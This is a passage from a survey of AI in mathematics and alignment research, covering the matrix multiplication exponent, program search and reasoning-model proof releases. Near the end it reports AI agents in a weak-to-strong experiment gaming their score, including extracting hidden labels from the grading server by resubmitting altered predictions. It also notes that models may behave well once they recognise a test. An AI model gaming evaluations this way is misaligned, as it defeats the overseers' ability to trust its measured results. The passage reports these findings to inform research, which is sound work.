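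The earlier program stored its parameters in an irregular tree and processed it node by node. The new one pads the tree with dummy nodes so that it fits into regular arrays, which graphics processors can handle in parallel. It then improves all the proportions together by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The final step rounds the solution to fractions and checks the bound in exact arithmetic.

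This program lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the program, with each version running for about five hours on one graphics processor, and lowered the bound by another 0.000065, about 40% of the total reduction.

The gradient method's share also includes the benefit of moving to level 4. AlphaEvolve's share also includes the benefit of more computing time, because each new version started from the best solution its parent had found. Dupont and colleagues do not report how far the original program would have got if they had run it for longer.

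Their solution was not the best possible at level 4. By early October, a certificate published online had lowered the bound to 2.371169353, and Zadeh then lowered it to 2.37115924. He used a conventional optimization method and required many parameters to be equal, which cut their number by about 97%, to 212,820. He credits part of the approach to notes from Eric Naslund, who had recently improved the lower bound for cap sets.

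Larger gains were unlikely. Dupont and colleagues expected them to require new mathematical ideas, and theorists had proved limits on what the laser method could achieve. If each copy of a tensor takes r multiplications to compute but yields only s independent ones, no analysis of the tensor's powers can prove a bound on ω below 2 log r / log s. In 2019 Josh Alman calculated that this limit is about 2.168 for tensors of the Coppersmith–Winograd type, so the laser method cannot prove that ω is 2 with any of them.

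### OpenAI's bounds

An OpenAI model started from polynomial multiplication instead of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, describes the model as internal and unreleased. OpenAI released the proof of the 9/4 bound on 6 October, among hundreds of other results. Zadeh's paper has the same date.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Source | Approach |
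|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August | ω < 2.371177 | Dupont and colleagues | laser method, level 4 |
| 24 September | ω < 2.258 | OpenAI | polynomial multiplication |
| 2 October | ω ≤ 2.25 | OpenAI | polynomial multiplication |
| by 6 October | ω < 2.371169353 | public certificate | numerical optimization |
| 6 October | ω < 2.37115924 | Zadeh | laser method, level 4 |
| 24 November | ω = 2.25 | OpenAI | geometry of tensors |

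The drop from 2.3712 to 2.25 is about 28 times as large as everything the laser method had gained since 1990.

### Six products from four multiplications

A tensor that Strassen used in the 1980s shows the main idea. Suppose one wants the three sums

x₀y₁ + x₁y₀, x₀y₂ + x₂y₀ and x₀y₃ + x₃y₀,

which contain six products. Choose a small number ε and compute x₀y₀ and the three products (x₀ + εxᵢ)(y₀ + εyᵢ), which takes four multiplications. Subtracting x₀y₀ from each of the three and dividing by ε leaves

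x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ + εxᵢyᵢ.

The last term vanishes as ε approaches zero. Dario Bini showed in 1980 how to remove ε at the end without changing the exponent.

The difficulty is that the six products are added in pairs, so they are not independent. The laser method deals with this by deleting blocks, and in 1986 Strassen obtained an upper bound of 2.479 on the exponent from tensors of this type. The OpenAI proof keeps all the products. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, identify the proof's central ingredient as a separation principle for blocks that share a factor.

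*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an elementary version of this principle. A standard symmetry turns products that share an output into products that share their left factor. Suppose an efficient scheme multiplies one left factor by w right factors at once, but the task involves w different left factors, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on.

Pass puts the left factors into a single polynomial A(t) with A(0) = A₀, A(1) = A₁ and so on, and encodes the right factors in a similar way. For each value of t there is only one left factor, so the efficient scheme works. Running it for 2w − 1 values of t gives enough information to reconstruct w products for each of the w left factors. Ideally this would take w runs, so making the left factors independent less than doubles the number of runs. This increase does not affect the exponent, because w can be arbitrarily large.

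If r multiplications produce m products of this kind, using the scheme once for each of the three matrix dimensions gives

ω ≤ 3 log r / log m.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives a first example using Strassen's tensor, which is forty years old. For this tensor, r = 4 and m = 6, so ω is at most 2.3212, lower than any bound obtained with the laser method. Asymptotically, this is equivalent to multiplying 6-by-6 matrices with only 4³ = 64 multiplications, although the best known scheme for that size takes 153.

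### Packing polynomials

Polynomial multiplication leads to better schemes. The ordinary way to multiply two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes *a*² products. But the answer has only 2*a* − 1 coefficients, so it is enough to evaluate both polynomials at 2*a* − 1 points, multiply the values at each point, and reconstruct the answer from the results.

Pass generalizes a step of the OpenAI proof that gets three polynomial products from one. Suppose a polynomial A has to multiply c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Pass multiplies it by only c polynomials,

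Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁,

each of which has one more coefficient than the Pⱼ. Shifting the results by increasing powers of z and adding them cancels almost everything:

AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + zᶜ⁻¹AE_c = AP₁ − zᶜAP_{c+1}.

If c is large enough, the two terms on the right do not overlap, so one can read off AP₁. Because AE₁ = AP₁ − zAP₂, this also gives AP₂, then AP₃ and so on.

So far the extra coefficients cancel out the saving. But the right-hand side has a run of zeros between the end of AP₁ and the start of zᶜAP_{c+1}. Pass fills it with the middle coefficients of another product, AQ, by adding one coefficient of εQ to each Eⱼ. The c multiplications then give c + 2 results without lengthening the polynomials.

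Pass applies this packing to polynomials in 6d variables and repeats it many times. In each round:

- The polynomials become longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/c in every variable, so the number of multiplications grows by a factor of (1 + 3/c)^(6d).
- The size of the matrices that the algorithm can multiply grows by a factor of about (1 + 2/c)^(4d) in each dimension.

The exponent is the logarithm of the growth in the number of operations divided by the logarithm of the growth in size. For large c, this is close to (6 × 3)/(4 × 2) = 9/4. Pass's exact formula gives 3 when c = 2, about 2.367 when c = 10, and about 2.261 when c = 100.

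The result is an explicit algorithm that applies one fixed scheme recursively, as Strassen's does. Shpilka also gives an explicit algorithm. Neither is practical, because the fixed scheme is enormous.

### The proof in terms of prices

The OpenAI proof shows that such algorithms exist but does not construct one. It relies on Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, which he introduced in the same 1986 paper as the first version of the laser method.

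One can think of the theory as assigning prices to tensors. A price function, which Strassen called a spectral point, gives each tensor a number and follows four rules:

- A set of r independent multiplications has price r.
- The price of two independent problems together is the sum of their prices.
- The price of a product of two tensors is the product of their prices.
- If one can solve problem S by solving problem T, the price of S is no higher than the price of T.

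Many functions satisfy these rules, and Strassen proved that together the functions determine which problems reduce to which others asymptotically. In particular, 2^ω is the largest value that any of these functions assigns to the multiplication of 2-by-2 matrices. Proving an upper bound on ω therefore means bounding this value for every such function.

Amanov and colleagues explain how the argument works. Take any price function, and let 2ˢ be its price for 2-by-2 matrix multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials of length a is a problem with two inputs and one output, and there are six ways to exchange their roles. The identities that pack polynomial products together imply that the six prices multiply to at least a^(8s/3), while the evaluation method shows that each price is at most 2a − 1. So

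a^(8s/3) ≤ (2a − 1)⁶.

For very large a, this is possible only if 8s/3 is at most 6, which means that s is at most 9/4.

The limits on the laser method do not prevent this, because multiplying two polynomials of length *a* takes only 2*a* − 1 multiplications, and one can recover *a* independent multiplications from the product. The limit is therefore 2 log(2*a* − 1)/log *a*, which is about 2.20 for *a* = 1,000 and approaches 2 as *a* grows.

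Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. They constructed a function that obeys every rule the proof uses and assigns 2-by-2 multiplication the value 2^(9/4). In October they did not know whether it also obeys the rules for such functions that the proof does not use. If it does, they noted, ω must be 9/4.

### Why nothing can beat 9/4

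Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's bound of about 2.5n² multiplications, differed from n² only by a constant factor, which does not affect the exponent. OpenAI's proof of 24 November, a 111-page manuscript with several companion manuscripts, gave the first lower bound on ω above 2.

*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) describes a geometric way to assign values to shared information. It places the two input matrices and the output matrix at three points. Matrix multiplication uses three indices, each shared by two of the matrices. For example, the first input and the output share the row index. The value of one bit shared between two points is the distance between them, so the total for 2-by-2 matrices is the sum of the three distances.

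A choice between two independent multiplications is one bit that all three points share. Dividing the total by the amount needed for this bit gives a lower bound on ω. In ordinary flat space, that amount is half the perimeter of the triangle, so the bound is always 2, which was already known.

The proof instead places the points at the tips of a tripod, three arms of length 1 that meet in the middle, and measures distance along the arms. Each pair of tips is 2 apart, for a total of 6, and the shared bit contributes 8/3. The ratio of 6 to 8/3 is 9/4.

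The hard part is to prove that no algorithm can violate these prices. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument, which is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose some algorithm multiplies matrices with an exponent clearly below 9/4.
2. Consider networks of very small tensors that test whether all the words in a list are different. Sorting the list provides one such network.
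3. The supposed algorithm could make these networks smaller, and one could repeat this again and again.
4. A separate theorem shows that the cost of such a network per input bit is at least a fixed power of the word length, even if it tests many lists at once and shares work between them.
5. Repeated shrinking would eventually take the cost below this minimum, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

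Daniel Weis used the theorem about lists to show that some explicitly described problems need Boolean circuits whose size grows faster than the input.

### What the Lean proof covers

The Lean proof concerns programs that start from the matrix entries and constants and then add, subtract and multiply, with each operation counted as one step. The outputs must equal the entries of the matrix product as polynomials. For such programs, Lean has confirmed that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field, that is, any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

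OpenAI's written proof covers programs that use division, but the Lean proof does not. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields one can remove divisions without changing it. The written proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions. The Lean proof leaves out this bound.

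As of 30 November, Maier knew of no outside run of the Lean check. Go Check Yourself completed one by 5 December. That run used only Lean's standard mathematical library, so the result does not depend on unproved statements from the companion manuscripts.

None of this determines how many multiplications small matrices need. For 4-by-4 matrices, the formula n^(9/4)/2 gives a lower bound of only 12. At least 34 are known to be necessary, which rules out a scheme with fewer than 23, the number needed to give an exponent below 9/4. Neither bound rules out 47, so whether that many are enough for real or complex numbers remains open.

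### Reproductions and extensions

Researchers reproduced the upper bound within days. Sela Navot published a separate Lean proof on 7 October, the day after OpenAI's release, and extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field. Houxi Lü extended the key step to every field in a paper dated 12 October, and Amanov and colleagues did the same ten days later. Yuval Filmus, who had helped prove that earlier versions of the laser method could not give a bound below 2.3725, wrote another version with a Lean proof.

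Doğan and colleagues rewrote the argument using the "value" of a tensor, a concept that Coppersmith and Winograd had introduced for the laser method. Baitian Li's *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) develops the tensor constructions further.

The same ideas improved bounds for rectangular matrices. Suppose one multiplies an n-by-nᵏ matrix by an nᵏ-by-n one. The exponent is again at least 2, and the laser method achieved 2 for k up to about 0.321. OpenAI's September manuscript raised the limit to 0.465, and Przemysław Uznański reached 0.5 in October. For larger k, up to square matrices, the exponent is at most

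1 + k + 1/(4k),

which is 9/4 when k = 1. In November, Vassilevska Williams used the geometric method to show that the rectangular bounds are exact too.

Researchers in other fields quickly adopted the new bounds. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) uses them to calculate the running times of optimization algorithms, and *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026) uses the rectangular result to find shortest routes in networks.

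Some of the follow-up work also relied on AI. Zhou asked two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to study the November proofs and revisit questions he had posed earlier. They quickly solved several, including some about tensors with more than three sides.

The lower bound surprised specialists more than the upper bound did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Over the decades he had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω = 2. He had been sceptical but had no strong argument for a higher value.

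### Which approach was revived

Program search improved the laser method's bound only slightly. The August result lowered it by 0.00016, in line with most improvements since 1990, and within six weeks OpenAI had a bound more than 0.11 lower. Maier suggests that progress stalled near 2.37 because the true exponent is not 2. That explains little, since 2.37 is also far above the new bound of about 2.25. Strassen's old tensor gives a bound of 2.3212 when combined with the separation principle, which shows that the laser method itself was the obstacle.

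Strassen's asymptotic spectrum was the approach that did revive. Theorists had kept using it to prove limits on other methods, and Avi Wigderson and Jeroen Zuiddam published a long survey of it in 2026, but the last record for ω to come directly from Strassen's work was his 1986 bound. A general reasoning model made the theory productive again, and specialists are now developing it further. In *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026), for example, Péter Vrana and Zuiddam study the overall shape of the set of functions that make up the spectrum.

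Program search seems to have contributed nothing to the final answer. The published proofs do not use AlphaTensor's schemes, AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme or the numerical solution from August. Pass and Zhou cite the August paper only for its record. The upper bound combines ingredients mostly from the 1970s and 1980s with new polynomial identities and the separation principle. The OpenAI model may have had access to the program-search results, but the proof does not depend on them.

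A program search could probably have found some of the small identities, such as the one-line identity that gets six products from four multiplications. But an evaluator that counted only independent products would have given that identity a low score. The proof of the separation principle changed that scoring rule, which no search could have done.

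## Which features made these problems amenable

Cap sets and small multiplication schemes are so alike that it is impossible to tell from their successes alone which shared features mattered. Failed searches help, because any feature they also had is not enough by itself. If a search succeeded without a feature, that feature is not necessary.

There are seven main candidates:

- Exact, cheap check: code decides without error whether a candidate is valid, fast enough to test as many candidates as the search needs.
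- Partial credit: two candidates that both miss the record usually get different scores, and the higher-scoring one is the better starting point.
- One object settles the claim: a single finite construction proves the result, with no further argument about all sizes or all cases.
- Short description: a program much shorter than the object can generate it.
- Score is the goal: a candidate can raise its score only by getting closer to the result that people want.
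- Skeleton: people can write fixed code that rules out most bad candidates in advance.
- Little earlier search: nobody had already spent much computing time on the problem.

The table applies these definitions to five searches that produced new results and four that did not. A question mark means the published accounts do not settle the point.

| Search | Result | Exact check | Partial credit | One object | Short description | Score is the goal | Skeleton | Little searched |
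|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, 4-by-4 matrices modulo 2 | 47, a record | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | yes |
| FunSearch, cap set in dimension 8 | 512, a record | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 4-by-4 complex matrices | 48, a new scheme | yes | yes | yes | yes, unused | yes | yes | partly |
| AlphaEvolve, 64-by-64 grid without isosceles triangles | 112, a record | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | no |
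| AlphaEvolve, laser method at level 4 | 2.371177, a record | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 3-by-3 matrices | 23, no gain | yes | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | no |
| AlphaEvolve, sums and differences | fell short | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| AlphaEvolve, Erdős discrepancy problem | 380 terms of 1,160 | yes | misleading | yes | ? | yes | ? | no |
| AlphaEvolve, triangles in graphs, first evaluator | false record | no | yes | yes | ? | no | ? | no |

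### What program search needed

All five new results passed an exact check. The first evaluator for triangles in graphs was inexact, so AlphaEvolve appeared to beat a proven optimum. Only the last step has to be exact. The search for the 48-multiplication scheme used decimals until the evaluator rounded them, and the August 2026 bound on ω also began as a numerical solution.

The more often a search runs its check, the faster the check must be. AlphaEvolve runs its check less often than FunSearch, so each test can take far longer.

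In all five cases, one finite object was also enough to prove the result. When a claim covered every size, program search alone could not prove it. AlphaEvolve's programs produced optimal tilings for every perfect square, but they could not prove that no tiling could use fewer tiles. People had to prove AlphaTensor's formula for skew-symmetric matrices. Having a result that one finite object can prove is still far from sufficient for success, because all four unsuccessful searches in the table had this feature too.

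The successes met the condition that the score be the goal, but only in a narrow sense, because the scores measured the records perfectly and the larger questions loosely. FunSearch's set of 512 points was a record in dimension 8, but it did not improve the lower bound on the growth constant. Fewer multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices are likewise of little use for determining ω.

The evidence on partial credit is mixed. FunSearch's evolution depends on it, and none of five runs without evolution found the full list of 3,003 words. Yet Kauers and Moosbauer's random walk reached 47 multiplications without using a score to choose between flips. It kept each shorter scheme it found, but did not measure which of two 49-multiplication schemes was closer to one with 48.

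Partial credit can also mislead, as it did in the Erdős discrepancy problem and in the search for 17 points without a convex hexagon. Researchers can easily see in advance that a score gives partial credit, but they usually have to run the search to learn whether candidates with better scores are better starting points.

Of the three systems, only FunSearch needed solutions with short descriptions, because it evolves just 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme has no obvious pattern. In search mode, AlphaEvolve passes the best construction from one program to the next, so no program has to generate it from scratch. A short description also does not guarantee success, since AlphaEvolve missed the best known construction for sums and differences, which is a simple shape.

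FunSearch also relied most on a skeleton. In the same test with the 3,003 words, no run succeeded without one, but for the 512-point cap set the skeleton contained little beyond the definition. AlphaEvolve can start from crude code. Its users' hints and reformulations improved the results but were not always essential.

Records were easier to set on problems with little earlier search, but this condition wasn't necessary. Sander's circle-packing records were all for numbers of circles that researchers had studied little. The isosceles-triangle record, however, came after months of work with another AI system.

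### Exact scores without new records

*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark that tests several of these features by giving language models 69 construction problems from fourteen families, such as codes, graphs and sets without evenly spaced points. Two separately written programs check each answer. The score is the ratio of the answer's size to that of a reference construction, inverted for problems where smaller is better, so a score of 1 matches the reference and a higher score beats it.

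For 30 of the problems, the reference was the best published construction. For the other 39, Zhang generated a baseline with standard code, which may be weaker than what specialists have published. Three models also took the test with web access, four processor threads and two hours per problem:

| Model, at high effort | Average against published records | Average against baselines |
|---|---|---|
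| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with tools | 0.961 | 1.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with tools | 0.985 | 2.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra with tools | 0.998 | 1.76 |

None of the models beat any of the 30 published records. One task was to connect as many points as possible so that each has at most four neighbours and no two are more than five steps apart. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra connected 203 points; the record is 364. With tools, the same model produced a code with 177,147 words, nine times the baseline.

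All 69 problems had an exact check and a graded score, so these two features do not guarantee a record. The models did far better where the reference was a quick computation than where specialists had worked on it, and this difference between the columns fits the idea that earlier search matters. But the two groups contain different problems, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. The scores close to 1 may also overstate the models' ability, since web access let them look up published constructions.

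The records were not all at their theoretical limit. In one problem about sets without evenly spaced points, the proven upper bound is 11.6 times the size of the best known construction. Two hours per problem is also far less than AlphaEvolve typically gets, so the result is better evidence about the features than about what a long search could find.

### What the reasoning models did without

The proof that ω is at most 9/4 was one of hundreds of results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to a single agent.

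Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put together these figures:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems posed | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a result | 372 | 9% of those posed |
| Complete solutions | about 234 | 63% of results |
| Solutions of special cases | about 100 | 27% of results |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of results |
| Complete Lean proofs | about 156 | 42% of results |

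A counterexample resembles a record construction because one object can refute a general claim. The other four-fifths of the results mostly prove or disprove statements about infinitely many cases, which a construction alone cannot settle.

The Hirsch conjecture shows the difference. It concerns polyhedra, which are flat-sided bodies in any number of dimensions. Hirsch proposed that on a polyhedron with n sides in d dimensions, one can get from any corner to any other by following at most n − d edges. A cube, for example, has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture with one polyhedron that needs about 5% more edges than Hirsch's limit.

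The weaker "polynomial" version requires only that some polynomial in n and d always bounds the distance. No single polyhedron can refute this, because a larger polynomial can always accommodate it. A disproof needs an infinite family of polyhedra whose distances provably outgrow every polynomial, while a proof has to cover every polyhedron. OpenAI has released a solution, and Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes it as the end of an era in optimization.

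A claim about running time can be equally impossible for an evaluator to verify. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in late October that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Roughly, the hypothesis is that any method for solving a certain kind of logical puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An evaluator can time a fast method on examples, but no set of examples establishes how the running time grows as the puzzles get arbitrarily large.

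None of these problems came with a score to climb. The model needed a precise statement, and other people needed a proof that they or a computer could check. Most of the seven features therefore drop off the list:

| Feature | AlphaTensor | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | necessary | necessary | necessary at the end | necessary, for the proof |
| Cheap check | necessary | necessary | less important | not needed |
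| Partial credit | not tested separately | necessary | helped | not needed |
| One object settles the claim | necessary | necessary | necessary | not needed |
| Short description | not needed | necessary | not needed | not needed |
| Score is the goal | necessary | necessary | necessary | the formal statement must match the question |
| Skeleton | game rules took its place | necessary for the long lists | helped | not needed |
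| Little earlier search | helped | helped | helped | unclear |

The check can be slow because it needs to succeed only once. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, in 88 hours. Writing and checking the Lean proof took another 17 hours. A search that ran a million such checks one after another would take almost 2,000 years.

Little is known about what these models did instead of working to raise a score. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts. The model may well have tested small cases or ranked partial ideas, but it would have had to devise those measures itself, whereas AlphaEvolve's users spent months refining theirs.

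### What the errors show about checking

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired fourteen. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction from it. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, the release notes had included a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

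Anyone can check a cap set of 512 points by testing all the triples in the list, without trusting another paper. But an error in one proof can spread to others that rely on it. OpenAI's proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions runs to 62 pages and uses two other new results from the same release, and a mistake in either could invalidate it.

Proof assistants also catch errors such as a wrong sign, which human authors and referees miss too. The start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. All were minor and correctable. They are little evidence of whether people or models make more mistakes, because these papers had been in use for years while OpenAI's were a few days old.

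Formalization used to take too much work for routine use, and it can still take much more work than writing the paper. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page paper that cites a deep theorem. The theorem was not in Lean's library, so the formal version had to prove it from first principles. But the time required is falling quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

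Even with a complete Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the October results. Some statements are much harder to check than others. One of the results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, in part of the region where they might have been. Its proof takes 199 pages, but the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. A new field with unsettled definitions would have no standard definition to use.

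DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object in *The Industrialization of Noise* that even a correct formal proof isn't yet mathematical knowledge. The two computer scientists and Alan Perlis similarly argued in 1979 that people come to accept a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton call the October release "industrial pollution" that will use up the limited attention of the people who do this work.

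The objection is more about understanding than truth. A Lean proof can establish that ω is at most 9/4 even if nobody can explain why. In that case, though, several groups reworked the argument within weeks, which is what DeMillo and Lipton ask for. There may not be enough specialists to do the same for the hundreds of other results, most of which are less famous than ω.

### Which attempts get reported

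Research groups publish the records they find but usually not the months-long searches that find nothing, so a list of successes is poor evidence of how often a method works. FunSearch found its 512-point cap set in 4 of 140 runs, a figure known only because the researchers included it in their supplement. Georgiev and colleagues were unusual in reporting every problem they tried.

OpenAI's reports have become more informative about failures. For First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, OpenAI sometimes presented the best of several attempts, chosen by people. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) offers "a selection of ten results". Zvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find those solutions would cost about $2,000. Because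 that estimate covers ten known successes, it can't be used to budget for the next open problem.

In September OpenAI reported that it had tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, using about 300 billion output tokens, according to a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. About 130 billion of these went into its success, solving Navier–Stokes, and the remaining 170 billion went to the other problems.

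According to the October release, the model tried about 4,000 problems, nearly eleven for each one on which it made progress. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If an unsuccessful attempt cost as much as a successful one, the true cost per result was nearly eleven times higher.

Even when the number of problems attempted is known, the success rate depends on who chose them. Leech and colleagues note that 9% is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates cannot be compared without a common list, because a list of 4,000 problems may well contain harder ones than a shorter list. The lower rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had become worse.

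Researchers also choose problems that suit the tools. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection containing only open problems whose solutions a computer can check. Georgiev and colleagues mostly picked questions where a construction would be useful. Choosing problems this way makes experiments easier to run, but it weakens the evidence for the list of features. Every AlphaEvolve success has an exact check partly because AlphaEvolve cannot start without an evaluator, so there are no attempts without one for comparison. The argument that an exact check is necessary rests mainly on how the system works and on what happened when evaluators had flaws.

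A quick exact check, a graded score and little competition can also let a search set a record without anyone understanding the problem better. Epoch AI warned that computing power alone might produce a 47-multiplication scheme with no insight. The warning also fits some existing results, such as the hexagon packings that Kravatskiy and colleagues found by running a finished program for longer. FunSearch's cap set was more useful because people studied its structure and because Lu later had a theory in which to use it.

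## Whether alignment theory shares these features

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. For some of its open problems, code can test a proposed method and return a score. Others are stated precisely enough that a proof would settle them, but nothing measures how close a failed attempt came. For the rest, researchers have not agreed on what conditions a solution must satisfy. The record in mathematics suggests that program search can help only with the problems that can be scored, and that reasoning models can also help with those that need a proof.

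### Estimating what a neural network will do

If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. A capable model may also recognize an obvious test and behave well, as AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests, points out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate the probability of such rare failures from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes experiments in which methods with access to a model's internals beat plain sampling.

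ARC has since moved to simpler networks with random weights, and in 2026 it turned part of this work into a public contest. In the warm-up round, the network takes in 256 random numbers and passes them through eight layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. Given the weights, a contestant's algorithm has to estimate the average output over all possible inputs. The score depends on the squared error, and the algorithm can use only a limited number of arithmetic operations.

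That limit allows roughly 65,000 runs of the network, so the obvious method is to try that many random inputs and average the results. But reducing the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. ARC hopes to do better by calculating how the statistics of the signals change from layer to layer. For example, if a signal follows the standard bell curve, replacing its negative values with zero gives an average of exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so no sampling is needed. After several layers the signals depend on one another in complicated ways, and ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper. The next round therefore uses 32 layers and four times the computing budget, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

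The probability of an event is also the average of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. So better estimates of averages are a step towards estimating the probability of rare behaviour.

The contest suits automated search because every small improvement raises the score, and the organizers can find the true averages almost exactly by running the network far more times than contestants are allowed to. ARC encourages entrants to use language models, and many apparently did in the warm-up round. The best entries in that round fed the estimates from ARC's own algorithm into small trained networks.

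The score matches ARC's goal less well. ARC ultimately wants to analyse trained networks, and is betting that it can adapt methods for random ones to each step of training. A contest on trained networks would be easier to win in an unhelpful way, because entrants could train a separate model to guess the answers from the weights. ARC warns that the current contest has a loophole too, because a program can cheat the operation counter by changing numbers held in memory.

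### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Weak-to-strong supervision experiments simulate this situation with two models. A small model, the weak teacher, labels training examples, some incorrectly. A larger model, the strong student, learns from those labels, and the aim is for it to do as well as if they had all been correct.

Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

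PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the student's accuracy after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student would get 80% with correct labels. If the student gets 65% after learning from the teacher, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

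*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents tried to raise this score. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace, and the agents shared findings and code. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents could train models and send predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR but kept the correct labels hidden.

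Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example above, these scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test set.

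One of their simpler methods reached 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them. Another reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the structure of the student's existing internal representations. Wen and colleagues describe this idea as alien, but say they could still understand it.

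The agents had more freedom than AlphaEvolve's language model, which edits a program inside a fixed loop. In early tests they did worse when they had to follow prescribed steps. Wen and colleagues also argue against selecting ideas by score alone. If training fails because one setting is too high, an evolutionary search may abandon the whole idea, whereas an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. But the agents improved faster when each started with a different, loosely described research direction, because they soon converged on a few ideas when they chose their own.

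The researchers tested whether two of the methods transferred to separate datasets, one about checking mathematical answers and one about checking code. One method worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. When they applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

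- For mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher.
- For code, they wrote and ran tests to find out which solutions worked.
- They trained models from many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- They extracted hidden labels from the server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the PGR went up or down. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

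Limiting the number of submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Researchers can calculate the PGR only because they have the correct labels. People supervising a system that knows more than they do will not have those labels, so they cannot measure how much of the gap they have recovered.

### Training away ten alignment failures

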